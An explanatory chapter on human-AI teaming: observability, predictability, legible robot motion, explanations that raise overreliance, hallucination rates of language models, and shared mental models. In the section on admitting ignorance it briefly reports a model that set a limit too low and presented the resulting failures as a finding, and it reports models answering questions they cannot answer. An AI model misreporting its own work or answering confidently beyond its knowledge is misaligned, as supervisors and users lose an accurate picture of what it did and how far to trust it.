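### Automation that hides its effort

When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, one wing loses more lift than the other, and the autopilot corrects for the difference. The aircraft keeps flying level, so the crew may not notice anything until the autopilot can barely correct any further. They may then take over too late, or unprepared, and have trouble steadying the aircraft. Klein and his colleagues say that this kind of problem has contributed to several aviation accidents and incidents.

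The crew can't judge the danger from how the plane is flying, because it stays just as level when the autopilot is using 90% of its available correction as when it is using 10%. A human pilot who had to pull harder and harder on the controls would probably mention it.

Designers usually respond by adding an alarm that goes off when some reading crosses a threshold. In practice, fixed thresholds tend to trigger the alarm too early or too late, because the same reading can be harmless in one situation and urgent in another. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an alarm sounds when an autopilot is using 60% of its available correction, and that a crew needs five minutes to find out what is wrong and prepare to take over. If the correction grows steadily, then

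time left = (100 − percentage in use) / growth per minute

| | Slow icing | Fast icing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per minute | 2 points | 10 points |
| Time left when the alarm sounds at 60% | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Percentage in use when 5 minutes are left | 90% | 50% |

When ice builds slowly, the alarm sounds 15 minutes before the crew needs it, and when ice builds fast, it sounds a minute too late. Moving the threshold improves the timing in one case and worsens it in the other. Gusts might also push the correction past 60% for a second or two when there is no ice, and crews who hear many false alarms may start to ignore them.

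An alarm that sounds when five minutes are left would suit both kinds of icing, though it might interrupt a crew doing something more urgent. The alarm also needs a measure of how close the machine is to its limit. An autopilot has one because its designers know the largest correction it can make. A search drone's image software may have no such measure, and its output may be the same whether it has missed a man under a tree or the wood is empty.

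The National Academies suggest that an AI system may need a model of its own performance and limitations, so that it can alert people when they should step in or attach accurate confidence levels to its outputs. They call this "self-awareness", by which they mean only that the system keeps track of its performance, not that it is conscious. In 2022 they listed whether this would improve coordination between people and AI as an open question.

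### Coactive design

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named observability and directability as two basic things that people need from automation. Observability lets people see what the machine is doing and will do next. Christoffersen and Woods also thought that people were too quick to blame "human error" when a person and a machine fail together. In their view, many human-machine systems work only because people make up for machines that communicate badly.

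No display can show everything, so designers still have to decide what people need to see. Many start by deciding how autonomous the machine should be, on a scale from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object that this scale leaves out what the person and the machine need from each other. A computer that only lists options is low on the scale, but it has a large influence on the decision if it omits some options and the person has no other way to find them. The scale also doesn't include the computer's reasons for a choice or its confidence in it, which a person may need to know when she has to approve that choice.

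*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns this objection into a design method. The designer works out who depends on whom for what, then uses this to decide what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. These requirements apply in both directions, so the machine may also need to observe and predict the person. The designer tries to provide enough of each for the parties to support one another, since too much information can be as bad as too little.

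A teammate may need help to do the work at all, which is a hard dependence, or only to do it faster or more reliably, which is a soft one. Messages such as "I'm running late" support soft dependences. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependences.

The designer lists the steps of a task in a table, along with the abilities each step requires, and uses colours to rate how well each party can do the step or help with it. In one row, a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis can steer around obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive through one. The robot gets yellow as the performer because it can make this judgment, but not reliably. Green would mean it needs no help, orange that it can do only part of the job, and red that it can't do it at all. The human operator gets yellow as the supporter because her help would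 make the judgment more reliable.

The designer then considers what her help requires:

- She can't judge an obstacle she can't see, so the robot has to show it to her (observability).
- Her answer has to change what the robot does (directability).
- She has to be able to count on the robot to ask before it drives on, or she would need to watch it all the time (predictability).

Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer. Whenever the robot was uncertain about an obstacle, the screen showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the operator didn't answer in time, the robot made the decision itself. This depends on the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the robot confidently classifies a ditch as level ground, it won't show a question, and the operator will have no reason to check.

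Johnson and his colleagues used their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a vehicle. Their team came first of 26, with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up had 39.

The robot couldn't recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose on a 3D model of the scene, which the robot's estimates kept up to date. When those estimates were off, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one in the sensor data. The operator could see the error and dragged the virtual hose back into line 34 times in five runs. Few other displays let people compare their own view of a situation with a machine's so directly.

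The operator could also pose a virtual copy of the robot's arms. The copy turned red if the real arms couldn't reach that position, so the operator learned about the limit before the robot moved. The operator used these virtual arms for 99% of arm commands in the hose task. The other 1% controlled individual joints manually, and without them the team would have failed three of the five runs.

The team first tried to automate the grasp with a fixed script. It kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. The final version showed each step in advance and let the operator pause, change, repeat or skip it. Eight of the 50 scripts in the hose runs still failed, but the team recovered each time.

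Winning a contest is fairly weak evidence for a design method, because the teams also differed in skill and in many technical choices. Counts of how the operator used the system are more informative. Half of the scripts needed some intervention, which suggests that the operator would often have struggled without a way to see and change what the system was about to do.

### Predictable and legible motion

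Robots can also reveal their intentions by how they move. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest one. For legibility, an observer who sees part of the movement judges how well it fits each goal G that the robot might have:

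P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−D)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and D is the detour, or the extra cost if G really is the goal:

D = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G

A path's legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement. Early moments count for more, which the formula achieves by weighting each time *t* by the time remaining out of a total of *T*:

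legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

Suppose a drone with a low battery could land at either of two spots 1 km ahead, one 200 m to the left and the other 200 m to the right. A searcher with a fresh battery watches the drone to decide which way to walk, and at first thinks both spots equally likely. The table compares two flights to the right-hand spot, one straight and one that swings out to the right first, when each is 500 m ahead of the start. Path lengths are in hundreds of metres.

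| | Direct flight | Wide flight |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 100 m right of the line | 300 m right of the line |
| Detour if the goal is the right-hand spot | 0 | 0.73 |
| Detour if the goal is the left-hand spot | 0.73 | 2.70 |
| Probability of the right-hand spot | 68% | 88% |

The wide flight is about 7% longer. It helps a searcher who doesn't know where the drone is going, because she can start walking sooner, but it would puzzle one who already knew.

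Dragan and her colleagues tested the distinction by showing people videos of reaching movements. They measured legibility by having viewers stop a video as soon as they were confident which object was the goal, and predictability by having people rate how well a movement matched what they had expected. The results confirmed that making a motion more legible can make it less predictable.

Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the robot's path could depart from what people expected. Exaggerated motion was significantly more legible within that limit, but beyond it, people found the motion confusing and were less confident that they knew the robot's intent. The formula does not account for this confusion because it includes only the goals on its list. A searcher who sees the drone fly a kilometre off to the right may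 decide that it is going somewhere else or is broken.

In Dragan (2015), *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, people worked with a physical robot on a shared task. The results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent, and increased people's trust or comfort. Later experiments have not settled how much a robot should exaggerate its motion, and in some of them straight movements conveyed intent better than curved ones.

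### Transparency displays and explanations

Software agents often have no body to move, so designers have to show their intentions on a screen. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model for this called situation awareness-based agent transparency. Its three levels follow Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The first covers the agent's status, goals and proposed actions, the second covers its reasoning, and the third covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. A display with all three would answer the pilots' questions about what the automation is doing, why, and what comes next.

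Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with 30 people who managed a group of uncrewed vehicles. An agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup, and sometimes the backup was better. When the display included more of the model's three levels, people chose the better plan more often and trusted the agent more. The extra information did not increase their workload or response time.

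More information doesn't always help people catch a machine's mistakes. In experiments by Wright and colleagues, an agent suggested routes for a convoy, and some suggestions were wrong. People accepted fewer of the wrong ones when they could see the agent's reasons. But when the researchers added information that made the situation more ambiguous, people became complacent again. Perhaps they found it easier to accept a suggestion than to work out what the extra information meant.

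Explanations of individual answers have a similar problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but explaining it raised accuracy no further than showing the system's confidence did. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

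Greater acceptance of this kind can do harm. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations lead people to accept an extra tenth of both its right and its wrong answers. They will accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, so they will be worse off overall if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. An explanation helps people predict failure only if it makes them more suspicious of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

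Language models explain themselves fluently, which makes their limits harder to judge. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

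### Admitting ignorance

The simplest warning a language model can give is to decline a question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent firm that evaluates AI models, measures how often models do this when they should. It covers factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

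This rate is the share of questions a model can't answer correctly that it answers anyway. It varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

A model can answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still be worse at showing the limits of its knowledge. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort.

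Readers can use the firm's published scores to estimate what a user should conclude when a model gives a full answer. The table shows roughly the results to expect from 1,000 of the test's questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 174 | 21% |

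Before seeing Argon's response to one of these questions, a user should expect a 52% chance of failure. If Argon gives a full answer, the chance that it is wrong is only 4%. For Opus 5.5, seeing a full answer lowers the chance of failure from 35% to 21%. Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly of the three models, but its user learns the least from seeing that it answered.

The best model to use depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a right answer earns 1 point and a missing or partial one earns nothing, Opus 5.5 scores highest when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.6 points, Carbon when it loses between about 0.6 and 4, and Argon when it loses more than about 4. Someone looking for ideas to check later might reasonably choose Opus 5.5, while someone checking a drug dose might prefer Argon. These figures apply only to the test's questions, which are hard, so all three models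 would probably fail less often on everyday ones.

Users also have to keep relearning how far to trust a model's answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on an earlier version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor. Two months later, on the current version of the test, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. A user who came to trust OpenAI's models more after the first change would have had some reason to lower that trust after the second.

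A model has fewer clear occasions to admit ignorance during a long task than when answering a question. In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low and then reported the resulting failures as a finding. It had no question to decline, and it could have warned its supervisor only if it had first detected that something had gone wrong.

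## How machines model and predict people

A machine that shows its status and limits is easier to predict, but interpredictability also requires the machine to predict the people it works with. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that explainable AI often helps people understand the machine without giving the machine a model of the person.

Suppose the operator of a search drone dismisses three alerts in a row without opening the pictures. She may have seen from the thumbnails that they showed sheep, she may be too busy to look, or she may have stopped trusting the drone. If she is busy, the drone should hold back all but urgent alerts, but that would be a mistake if she has got good at spotting sheep. The dismissals look the same in each case, so the drone needs other information about her to tell the cases apart.

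The table lists the main kinds of information, with examples from the hillside.

| | Example | What could change it | How the drone could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | She wants to check the stream next | An order, or a change of mind | Photograph the stream before she arrives |
| Role | She can call off the search | A handover to the next shift | Send that decision to her and nobody else |
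| Skills | She reads thermal images well | Weeks of practice | Send her the hardest images |
| Beliefs | She thinks the drone will land by the road | Something she sees or hears | Tell her that the landing spot has moved |
| Workload | She has six images waiting | The next radio call | Hold back minor alerts |

The drone has to check its estimate of her workload far more often than its record of her skills, because the estimate may be wrong within a minute, while the record may stay accurate for months.

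### Writing the model down

In 2017, the computer scientists Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams proposed a framework for giving robots and software agents explicit shared mental models. An agent built this way stores statements in formal logic. Some describe what each team member can do, can perceive and tends to do. Others describe a member's current state, including goals, beliefs, plans and workload. The rest cover the team's rules, roles, activities and equipment. Designers can attach probabilities to statements, for example that a medic notices a certain alarm only 80% of the time.

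Most updates come from what the agent sees and hears. If it sees a medic in a room, it records that she is there. If one team member tells another something, the agent records that the listener now believes it, because the framework assumes that teammates tell the truth. When a person orders a robot to go somewhere, the agent records the robot's new destination. It also records that the person wants to know when the robot has heard the order and when it has arrived.

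People seldom say how busy they are, so the framework estimates their workload from sensors. In one example, a medic is treating a victim and also has to send reports to the team leader. Her heart rate becomes less variable and she takes longer to reply, both signs of a heavy workload. When the estimate reaches the top band of the scale, the software identifies who else could send the reports and assigns the job to a robot. The framework also tracks heat and physical effort, which could produce some of the same signs.

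Scheutz et al. describe how such a model would help after a contamination incident at a football stadium. A robot finds a victim who needs treatment it cannot give, so it calls the nearest medic. Without a shared model, the medic has to ask whether the robot has the right supplies and then tell it to find some. The robot contacts the other robots one by one until it reaches one that has them, and that robot has to ask a second medic for permission. The first medic ends up waiting for the supplies. With a shared model, the robots already have a record of who has spare supplies and how long the medic has been working in a hot protective suit. One robot sets off with the supplies so that she doesn't have to carry any, and the other tells her they are coming.

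Another of their examples depends on what a person doesn't know. Two robots are carrying medical kits, and one is nearer to a medic than the other. The medic needs one kit, and a second site needs the other. The robots know only that she has heard about the farther robot's kit, and nobody can reach her by radio. She will probably walk towards the farther robot, so that robot goes to meet her and the nearer one goes to the second site. A plan based only on distances would have sent the nearer robot to meet the medic while she was walking away from it.

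In 2017 nobody had built the whole framework, although its authors had tried out parts of it on robots.

### Robots that share a model

*Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (Gervits, Thurston et al., 2020) tested some of these ideas with people. Each participant played an astronaut in a virtual spacecraft and worked with two autonomous robots. The main job was to mark landmarks on a map as a planetary rover reported them, one a minute. Meanwhile, some of the ship's 72 fuel tubes became damaged. Only the participant could switch a tube off and on, and only a robot could repair it.

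All the robots followed the same rules for patrolling and repairing. The two robots shared one store of knowledge in one condition and had separate stores in the other. Participants could compensate for the separate stores by telling one robot what the other was doing, but they generally didn't.

Teams whose robots shared a store repaired 54% of the damaged tubes, compared with 35% for the other teams. Their participants were also more accurate on the map task (81% against 63%). Robots without a shared store tended to end up in the same wing of the ship, or to spend half a minute travelling to a wing that the other robot had just dealt with. Participants' ratings of their workload did not differ reliably between conditions, perhaps because those whose robots shared a store put the effort they saved into the map task.

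However, the shared store held no information about what the participant knew or wanted. The experiment therefore shows that two robots help a person more when they share information about what each is doing, but not whether modelling the person helps. The sample was also small, at 26 people. The researchers excluded eight others for not following instructions, which they judged partly from very low scores, and this could distort a comparison of performance.

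*Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, a follow-up by Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, added a simple model of the participant. The robots kept a record of what anyone had told the participant, and when. If a robot found a damaged tube that its partner had reported 15 seconds earlier, it assumed the participant knew and did not report it again. If 35 seconds had passed, or the tube was about to fail, it repeated the report.

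The 23 participants each worked with three versions of the robots. Reactive robots spoke only when asked, and the teams repaired 21% of the tubes. Active robots volunteered information, and the teams repaired 25%. Proactive robots also offered to make the repair, so the participant only had to answer yes or no, and the teams repaired 36%. Only the difference between reactive and proactive robots was statistically significant. Pupil measurements indicated a lower mental load with active and proactive robots than with reactive ones, although participants' own ratings of workload hardly changed.

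Offering help seems to have mattered more than volunteering information. But it is hard to say how much the record of past messages contributed, because nobody tested proactive robots without it. Proactive robots also waited by the tube for an answer, while an active robot might have left for another wing by the time the participant decided what to do. A participant listening to the rover could easily have missed a report that the robots assumed the participant knew.

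### Inferring a goal from actions

When people don't say what they want, a machine can try to work it out from what they do. The usual method is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely a person with that goal is to act this way. Dragan and colleagues' formula for legible motion applies the same rule to a person watching a robot.

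To fill in P(actions | goal), designers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The number β sets how reliably people choose well. At zero they choose at random, and at a very high value they almost never make a mistake.

Suppose a drone is tracking a searcher who is walking either to the landing spot or to the stream, and the two seem equally likely. She reaches a fork. The left path is 7 minutes quicker to the landing spot and 4 minutes slower to the stream. If β is 0.2 per minute, she would go left about 80% of the time if she wanted the landing spot and about 30% of the time if she wanted the stream. She goes left, so the probability that she wants the landing spot becomes

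0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73

At a second fork with the same differences she goes left again, and the probability rises to

0.8 × 0.73 / (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27) = 0.88

If she went right at a third fork like these, it would fall back to about two-thirds. The second turn is new evidence only because she had a choice. If the left path continued without a fork, the drone would learn nothing more from her walking along it.

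A machine that overestimates how reliably people choose the best action will draw strong conclusions from too little evidence. If β were 1 instead of 0.2, the drone would assign a 98% probability to the landing spot after a single left turn, even if the searcher had misread her map.

Like the formula for legible motion, the calculation includes only the goals on its list. If the searcher is going back for a dropped glove, the drone will infer that she is heading for the landing spot or the stream. A person's actions also depend on what they believe. If the landing spot has moved and she hasn't heard, she will walk towards the old one, and a drone that assumes she knows the new location may conclude that she is heading somewhere else. To avoid this mistake, the drone has to consider combinations of goals and beliefs, which multiply quickly. Five goals and four sets of beliefs make 20 combinations.

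### Detecting that two teammates disagree

Software can run the same calculation for two people and compare the results. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, do this for surgical teams. For each team member *i*, they compute

P(xᵢ | actions) ∝ P(xᵢ) × ∏ P(action of *i* at each step | situation, xᵢ)

where xᵢ is that member's understanding of the task and ∏ means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. The software picks the most probable understanding for each member, and reports a mismatch if they differ.

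In one of their scenarios, a surgeon near the end of heart surgery asks for protamine, a drug that reverses the blood thinner heparin. The anesthesiologist should give it over 5 to 10 minutes, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. A resident may not know this, since heparin itself is given all at once. The surgeon can't see what the resident is doing because a sterile drape is in the way. Seo and colleagues cite a real case in which a resident made this mistake.

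Researchers simulated 300 operations, and in 155 of them the resident had the wrong plan. The mistake is obvious once the drug is flowing, so the useful test is whether the software can detect it when the surgeon makes the request. At that point, the software relies mainly on how much the resident has communicated, because the researchers made residents with the right plan communicate more. It detected the wrong plan in 119 of the 155 cases, or 77%.

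The software was right in 66% of all cases, however, which implies about 65 false alarms among the 145 residents who had the right plan. A warning raised the chance of a mismatch only from 52% to 65%. Real residents would presumably have the wrong plan much less often. If one in 20 did, and the software performed equally well, only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when lives are at stake, but a surgical team that hears 11 false alarms for every correct warning may start ignoring the software.

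Comparing only the most probable understandings also discards information. Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability to the surgeon expecting a gradual dose and a 55% probability to the resident expecting one. The software gives no warning because the most probable plans match, yet the chance that the two people disagree is about 46%. A coach that used this probability could warn the team whenever it exceeded a threshold the team had chosen.

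In a second scenario, one nurse asks another to fetch either sutures or a scalpel, and the software cannot tell which she asked for. It detected 76% of the misunderstandings after seven steps and 98.5% from the full record of about 30 steps, by which time the second nurse had usually made clear where she was going.

These are best-case figures because the simulated staff followed exactly the rules that the software used to interpret them, while real people follow unwritten rules. *Socratic* (2025) also proposes AI coaching to improve human teamwork.

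### Learning with a partner

A machine can learn how a particular person behaves by working with her. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, adapted cross-training from human teams by having a person and a robot swap jobs. In their task, a person placed three screws and a robot drilled them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next.

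The robot's model had two parts, one predicting what the person would do next and one setting the value of the robot's own actions. In each training round, the person and a virtual robot first did their normal jobs, and the software updated its predictions from what the person did. Then they swapped jobs, so the person did the robot's drilling, and the software raised the value of each action she took.

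The predictions came from counting:

probability of an action = (prior count + times seen) / (total prior count + total observations)

The prior count is the number of imaginary observations that the designer supplies at the start. With ten, split evenly between "places the next screw during drilling" and "waits", the predicted probability that the person will place the next screw starts at 50%. If she does so on the first three occasions, it rises to 8/13, or 62%. With only two imaginary observations, also split evenly, it would rise to 4/5, or 80%. A smaller prior count lets the robot learn faster, but one unusual action can also mislead it more.

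Nikolaidis and Shah compared this role-swapping method with one in which people rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. According to MIT News, military studies had found that merely telling people how well they did is an inefficient way to build a team. After training, the 36 participants marked what they wanted the robot to do at each stage. Their choices matched the robot's plan 96% of the time for those who had swapped roles and 75% for those who had given ratings.

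Participants then worked with a real robot. Among the 20 who preferred to place one screw while the robot drilled another, those who had swapped roles moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds on average, against 3.2 for the others. They spent 7.2 seconds waiting for it, against 10.2. (The paper calls this a 41% decrease, but it is a decrease of 29%.)

Swapping roles may not have caused all of this. People who took over the drilling showed the robot what they wanted, while those who rated its actions told it only whether they liked what it had just done. In a fairer comparison, the second group would also have demonstrated the drilling, but without swapping roles.

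Later researchers studied richer tasks and agents that trained for much longer than people would. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks in a cramped kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with people, because they had learned to expect a partner who played as they did. Agents that had trained with an imitation of human players did better with people.

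Training an agent with copies of itself works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent who plays worse than expected is only easier to beat. In joint work, however, a partner's unexpected move can ruin a good plan. Suppose two cooks deliver ten soups if they circle the kitchen in the same direction and four if they keep meeting head-on. Two copies that have learned to go clockwise always deliver ten. If one of them works with a person who goes clockwise half the time, the pair averages seven, whereas an agent that followed the person's lead would still help deliver ten.

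By 2025, these failures seemed to come more from a lack of varied experience than from a lack of insight into people. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler et al., 2025) found that agents trained separately could coordinate in the original game once their training included more of the situations a stranger might create. It concluded that the game was a poor test of coordination with strangers, and introduced a version with hidden information. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a huge variety of generated kitchens, and these agents worked better with real people than agents trained by rival methods did.

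These are real advances, but every player in Overcooked already knows that the goal is to deliver soup. An agent that helps a stranger plan a project or write a report also has to find out what the stranger wants.

### Language models as judges of their partners

A language model has an advantage over an agent trained only to cook soup, because it has learned from a vast amount of text by and about people. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models predict what collaborators do and think.

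In the experiment, 25 pairs of people did the Map Task, a classic social science exercise. One person, the guide, has a map with a route on it. The other, the follower, has a map showing only the landmarks and must draw the route from the guide's typed messages. In 13 of the pairs, the guide could see the route as the follower drew it.

At three points during the task, participants briefly recorded what they were thinking. Afterwards they reviewed their own actions one by one, using screenshots and the recordings to help them remember. For each action they chose labels for how clear the team's goal was, whether their partner seemed to understand, and why they had acted. The resulting dataset contains 2,987 actions, each labelled by the participant who took it.

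Six models then had to predict the next action and the next labels. Guides' actions were trivial to predict because guides could only send messages. GPT-5.5 correctly predicted the type of a follower's next action, such as a message or a drawn line, 56% of the time when the guide could see the drawing and 59% when the guide couldn't. Giving it the participants' own labels raised each figure by only two percentage points.

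The table shows how well two of the models predicted the labels in pairs where the guide could see the drawing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet is a general model, and Qwen3-4B is a small one the researchers trained on part of the data. The second column gives the average share of the most common label in the test sessions, which is roughly the score a program would get by always giving the same answer.

| Label | Commonest answer | Claude, followers | Claude, guides | Qwen, followers | Qwen, guides |
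|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How clear the goal is | 57% | 75% | 48% | 81% | 37% |
| Whether the partner understands | 71% | 76% | 51% | 84% | 40% |
| Why the person acted | 47% | 56% | 27% | 65% | 28% |

The models predicted followers fairly well, although Claude was only five points better than a constant answer at predicting whether a follower thought the guide understood. For guides, both models did worse than a constant answer on every label. This comparison is rough because the shares in the second column cover guides and followers together. Chen and colleagues suggest that guides do more planning and monitoring that never appears in their messages, while followers mostly react to instructions that the model can read.

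Even the good scores may overstate the models' ability, because the models could see the labels that the participant had given to earlier actions. A working partner would not provide these labels. Judging from the published averages, the researchers also held back only six sessions for testing, three of them with a visible drawing. On the other hand, the leading models of November 2026 are newer than both GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and may do better. Finally, everyone in the data was working with another person, so the scores don't measure how well a model can predict someone who is working with it.

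An assistant that can't infer a person's reasons can still ask for them. But Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that language models did less than people to check for mutual understanding in conversation, and tended to assume it instead.

### Adapting without becoming unpredictable

As Klein and his co-authors warned in 2004, a machine that adapts to a person can become harder for her to predict.

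Two teammates can fail to coordinate because both adapt to each other. For example, a searcher and a drone each choose one of two strips of hillside and want to cover different ones. Each predicts that the other will stay put, and moves if they are on the same strip. If they start together, they both move, end up together again, and repeat this forever. If each instead moves independently with probability *q*, they separate when exactly one of them moves, which has a probability of 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is zero when both always move, and one half when each moves half the time. If the drone stays put and only the searcher adapts, they separate at once.

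One remedy is for the machine to adapt at some times and keep its behavior fixed at others. Nikolaidis and Shah's robot learned in virtual training rounds and then followed a fixed plan during the real task. People who had trained it by swapping roles trusted it more and spent less time waiting for it, so in this case adaptation didn't seem to make the robot harder to work with. But a fixed plan can go out of date when people change how they prefer to work, as eight of the 36 participants did during the experiment. The robot's uncertainty about what people would do next was significantly different for those who had switched, and Nikolaidis and Shah suggest using this measure to detect such changes. A robot could then ask for another round of training instead of changing its plan without notice.

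A machine that has to adapt during the work can announce its changes. Suppose a fixed drone does what suits the searcher 70% of the time, and she predicts its actions correctly 95% of the time. An adaptive drone suits her 90% of the time, but she predicts its actions correctly only 60% of the time. If an action helps only when it suits her and she has predicted it, and the two are independent, the fixed drone helps about 67% of the time and the adaptive one 54%. The adaptive drone helps more often than the fixed one if she predicts it correctly more than about 74% of the time. If announcements raise her accuracy to 85%, it will help about 77% of the time, as long as listening to them doesn't take too much of her attention.

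Edgar and colleagues came closest to testing this remedy, with proactive robots that asked before starting a repair. The researchers had worried that participants would lose track of the ship if robots took the initiative, but participants' ratings of their own situation awareness hardly changed. However, the robots followed the same rules for every participant, so the experiment tested the effect of asking but not of adapting. A direct test would compare two machines that end up behaving the same way, but only one would change while people were working with it.

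Fixed limits on what a machine may do prevent the worst surprises, but they don't help people predict which permitted action it will choose.

People could also read and correct the machine's model of them, most easily when it consists of explicit statements. In robots built with parts of Scheutz and his co-authors' framework, a person could correct a false belief in all the robots by telling one of them. Many current agents keep their context in written files, which people can read and edit. But Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which such files made agents more expensive to run and generally didn't make them more successful. If a searcher reads in the drone's file that she prefers few alerts, this helps her predict the drone only if the file actually determines how many alerts it sends.

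## How shared understanding is lost and repaired during work

A drone's record of a searcher's preferences can be right when somebody writes it and wrong an hour later. What people know about each other goes out of date in the same way. Klein and colleagues think procedures and documentation can't entirely prevent this, because partners lose common ground in some respects while they build it in others. Two searchers talking by radio learn each other's plans, but each also sees things on the hillside that the other doesn't. Finding and repairing mismatches is therefore a normal part of working together.

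### The fundamental common ground breakdown

Klein and colleagues saw one kind of mismatch so often that they named it the fundamental common ground breakdown. It has four steps:

1. A believes that B knows something.
2. B doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he is supposed to.
3. B therefore doesn't ask about it.
4. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation that B knows.

In one of their examples, Gary had given a talk in Scotland, and his colleague Dave agreed to give it again in Vienna. Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation, and she sent the slides. Gary had also meant for her to send a text file with handouts for an exercise, but Veronica didn't think of a text file as a presentation. Dave had never heard of the handouts, so he didn't ask for them, and Gary assumed that he had everything. They discovered the misunderstanding only because Gary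 dropped in the day before the trip and was surprised to see Dave still putting materials together.

The Basic Compact obliges partners to repair a mismatch once they notice it, but in this breakdown the usual warning sign, a question, never comes. Suppose a coordinator is 80% sure that a searcher knows the drone's landing spot has moved. She assumes that anyone who didn't know would ask nine times out of ten. When he doesn't ask, her confidence rises to

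0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98

But a searcher who doesn't know that the spot could move will never ask. If that is the only reason he might not know about the move, she learns nothing from his silence and should still be only 80% sure.

Her mistake can also grow. Klein and colleagues point out that someone who wrongly assumes a teammate knows something keeps interpreting the teammate's actions on that assumption, and has to invent more and more elaborate explanations when they don't fit. If the searcher walks towards the old landing spot, the coordinator may decide that he is fetching something on the way. People often discover the problem only through a "coordination surprise", an event that makes no sense given what they believe, and by then there may have been an accident.

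### The fuel leak and the joint action ladder

Researchers studying how airline pilots make decisions gave a crew a simulated flight with a leak in one wing's fuel tank. Such leaks are rare, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make one wing lighter and change how the plane handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer answered, "No." This seemed to confirm that the gauge was faulty, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were really losing fuel.

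Watching the video afterwards, the captain and flight engineer thought that this answer had caused the problem. The first officer asked to see it again. He said the plane had been handling badly, and he had been so busy keeping it level that he had lost track of the others' discussion. He assumed they knew about the leak. He could still control the plane, so he didn't think he was having trouble.

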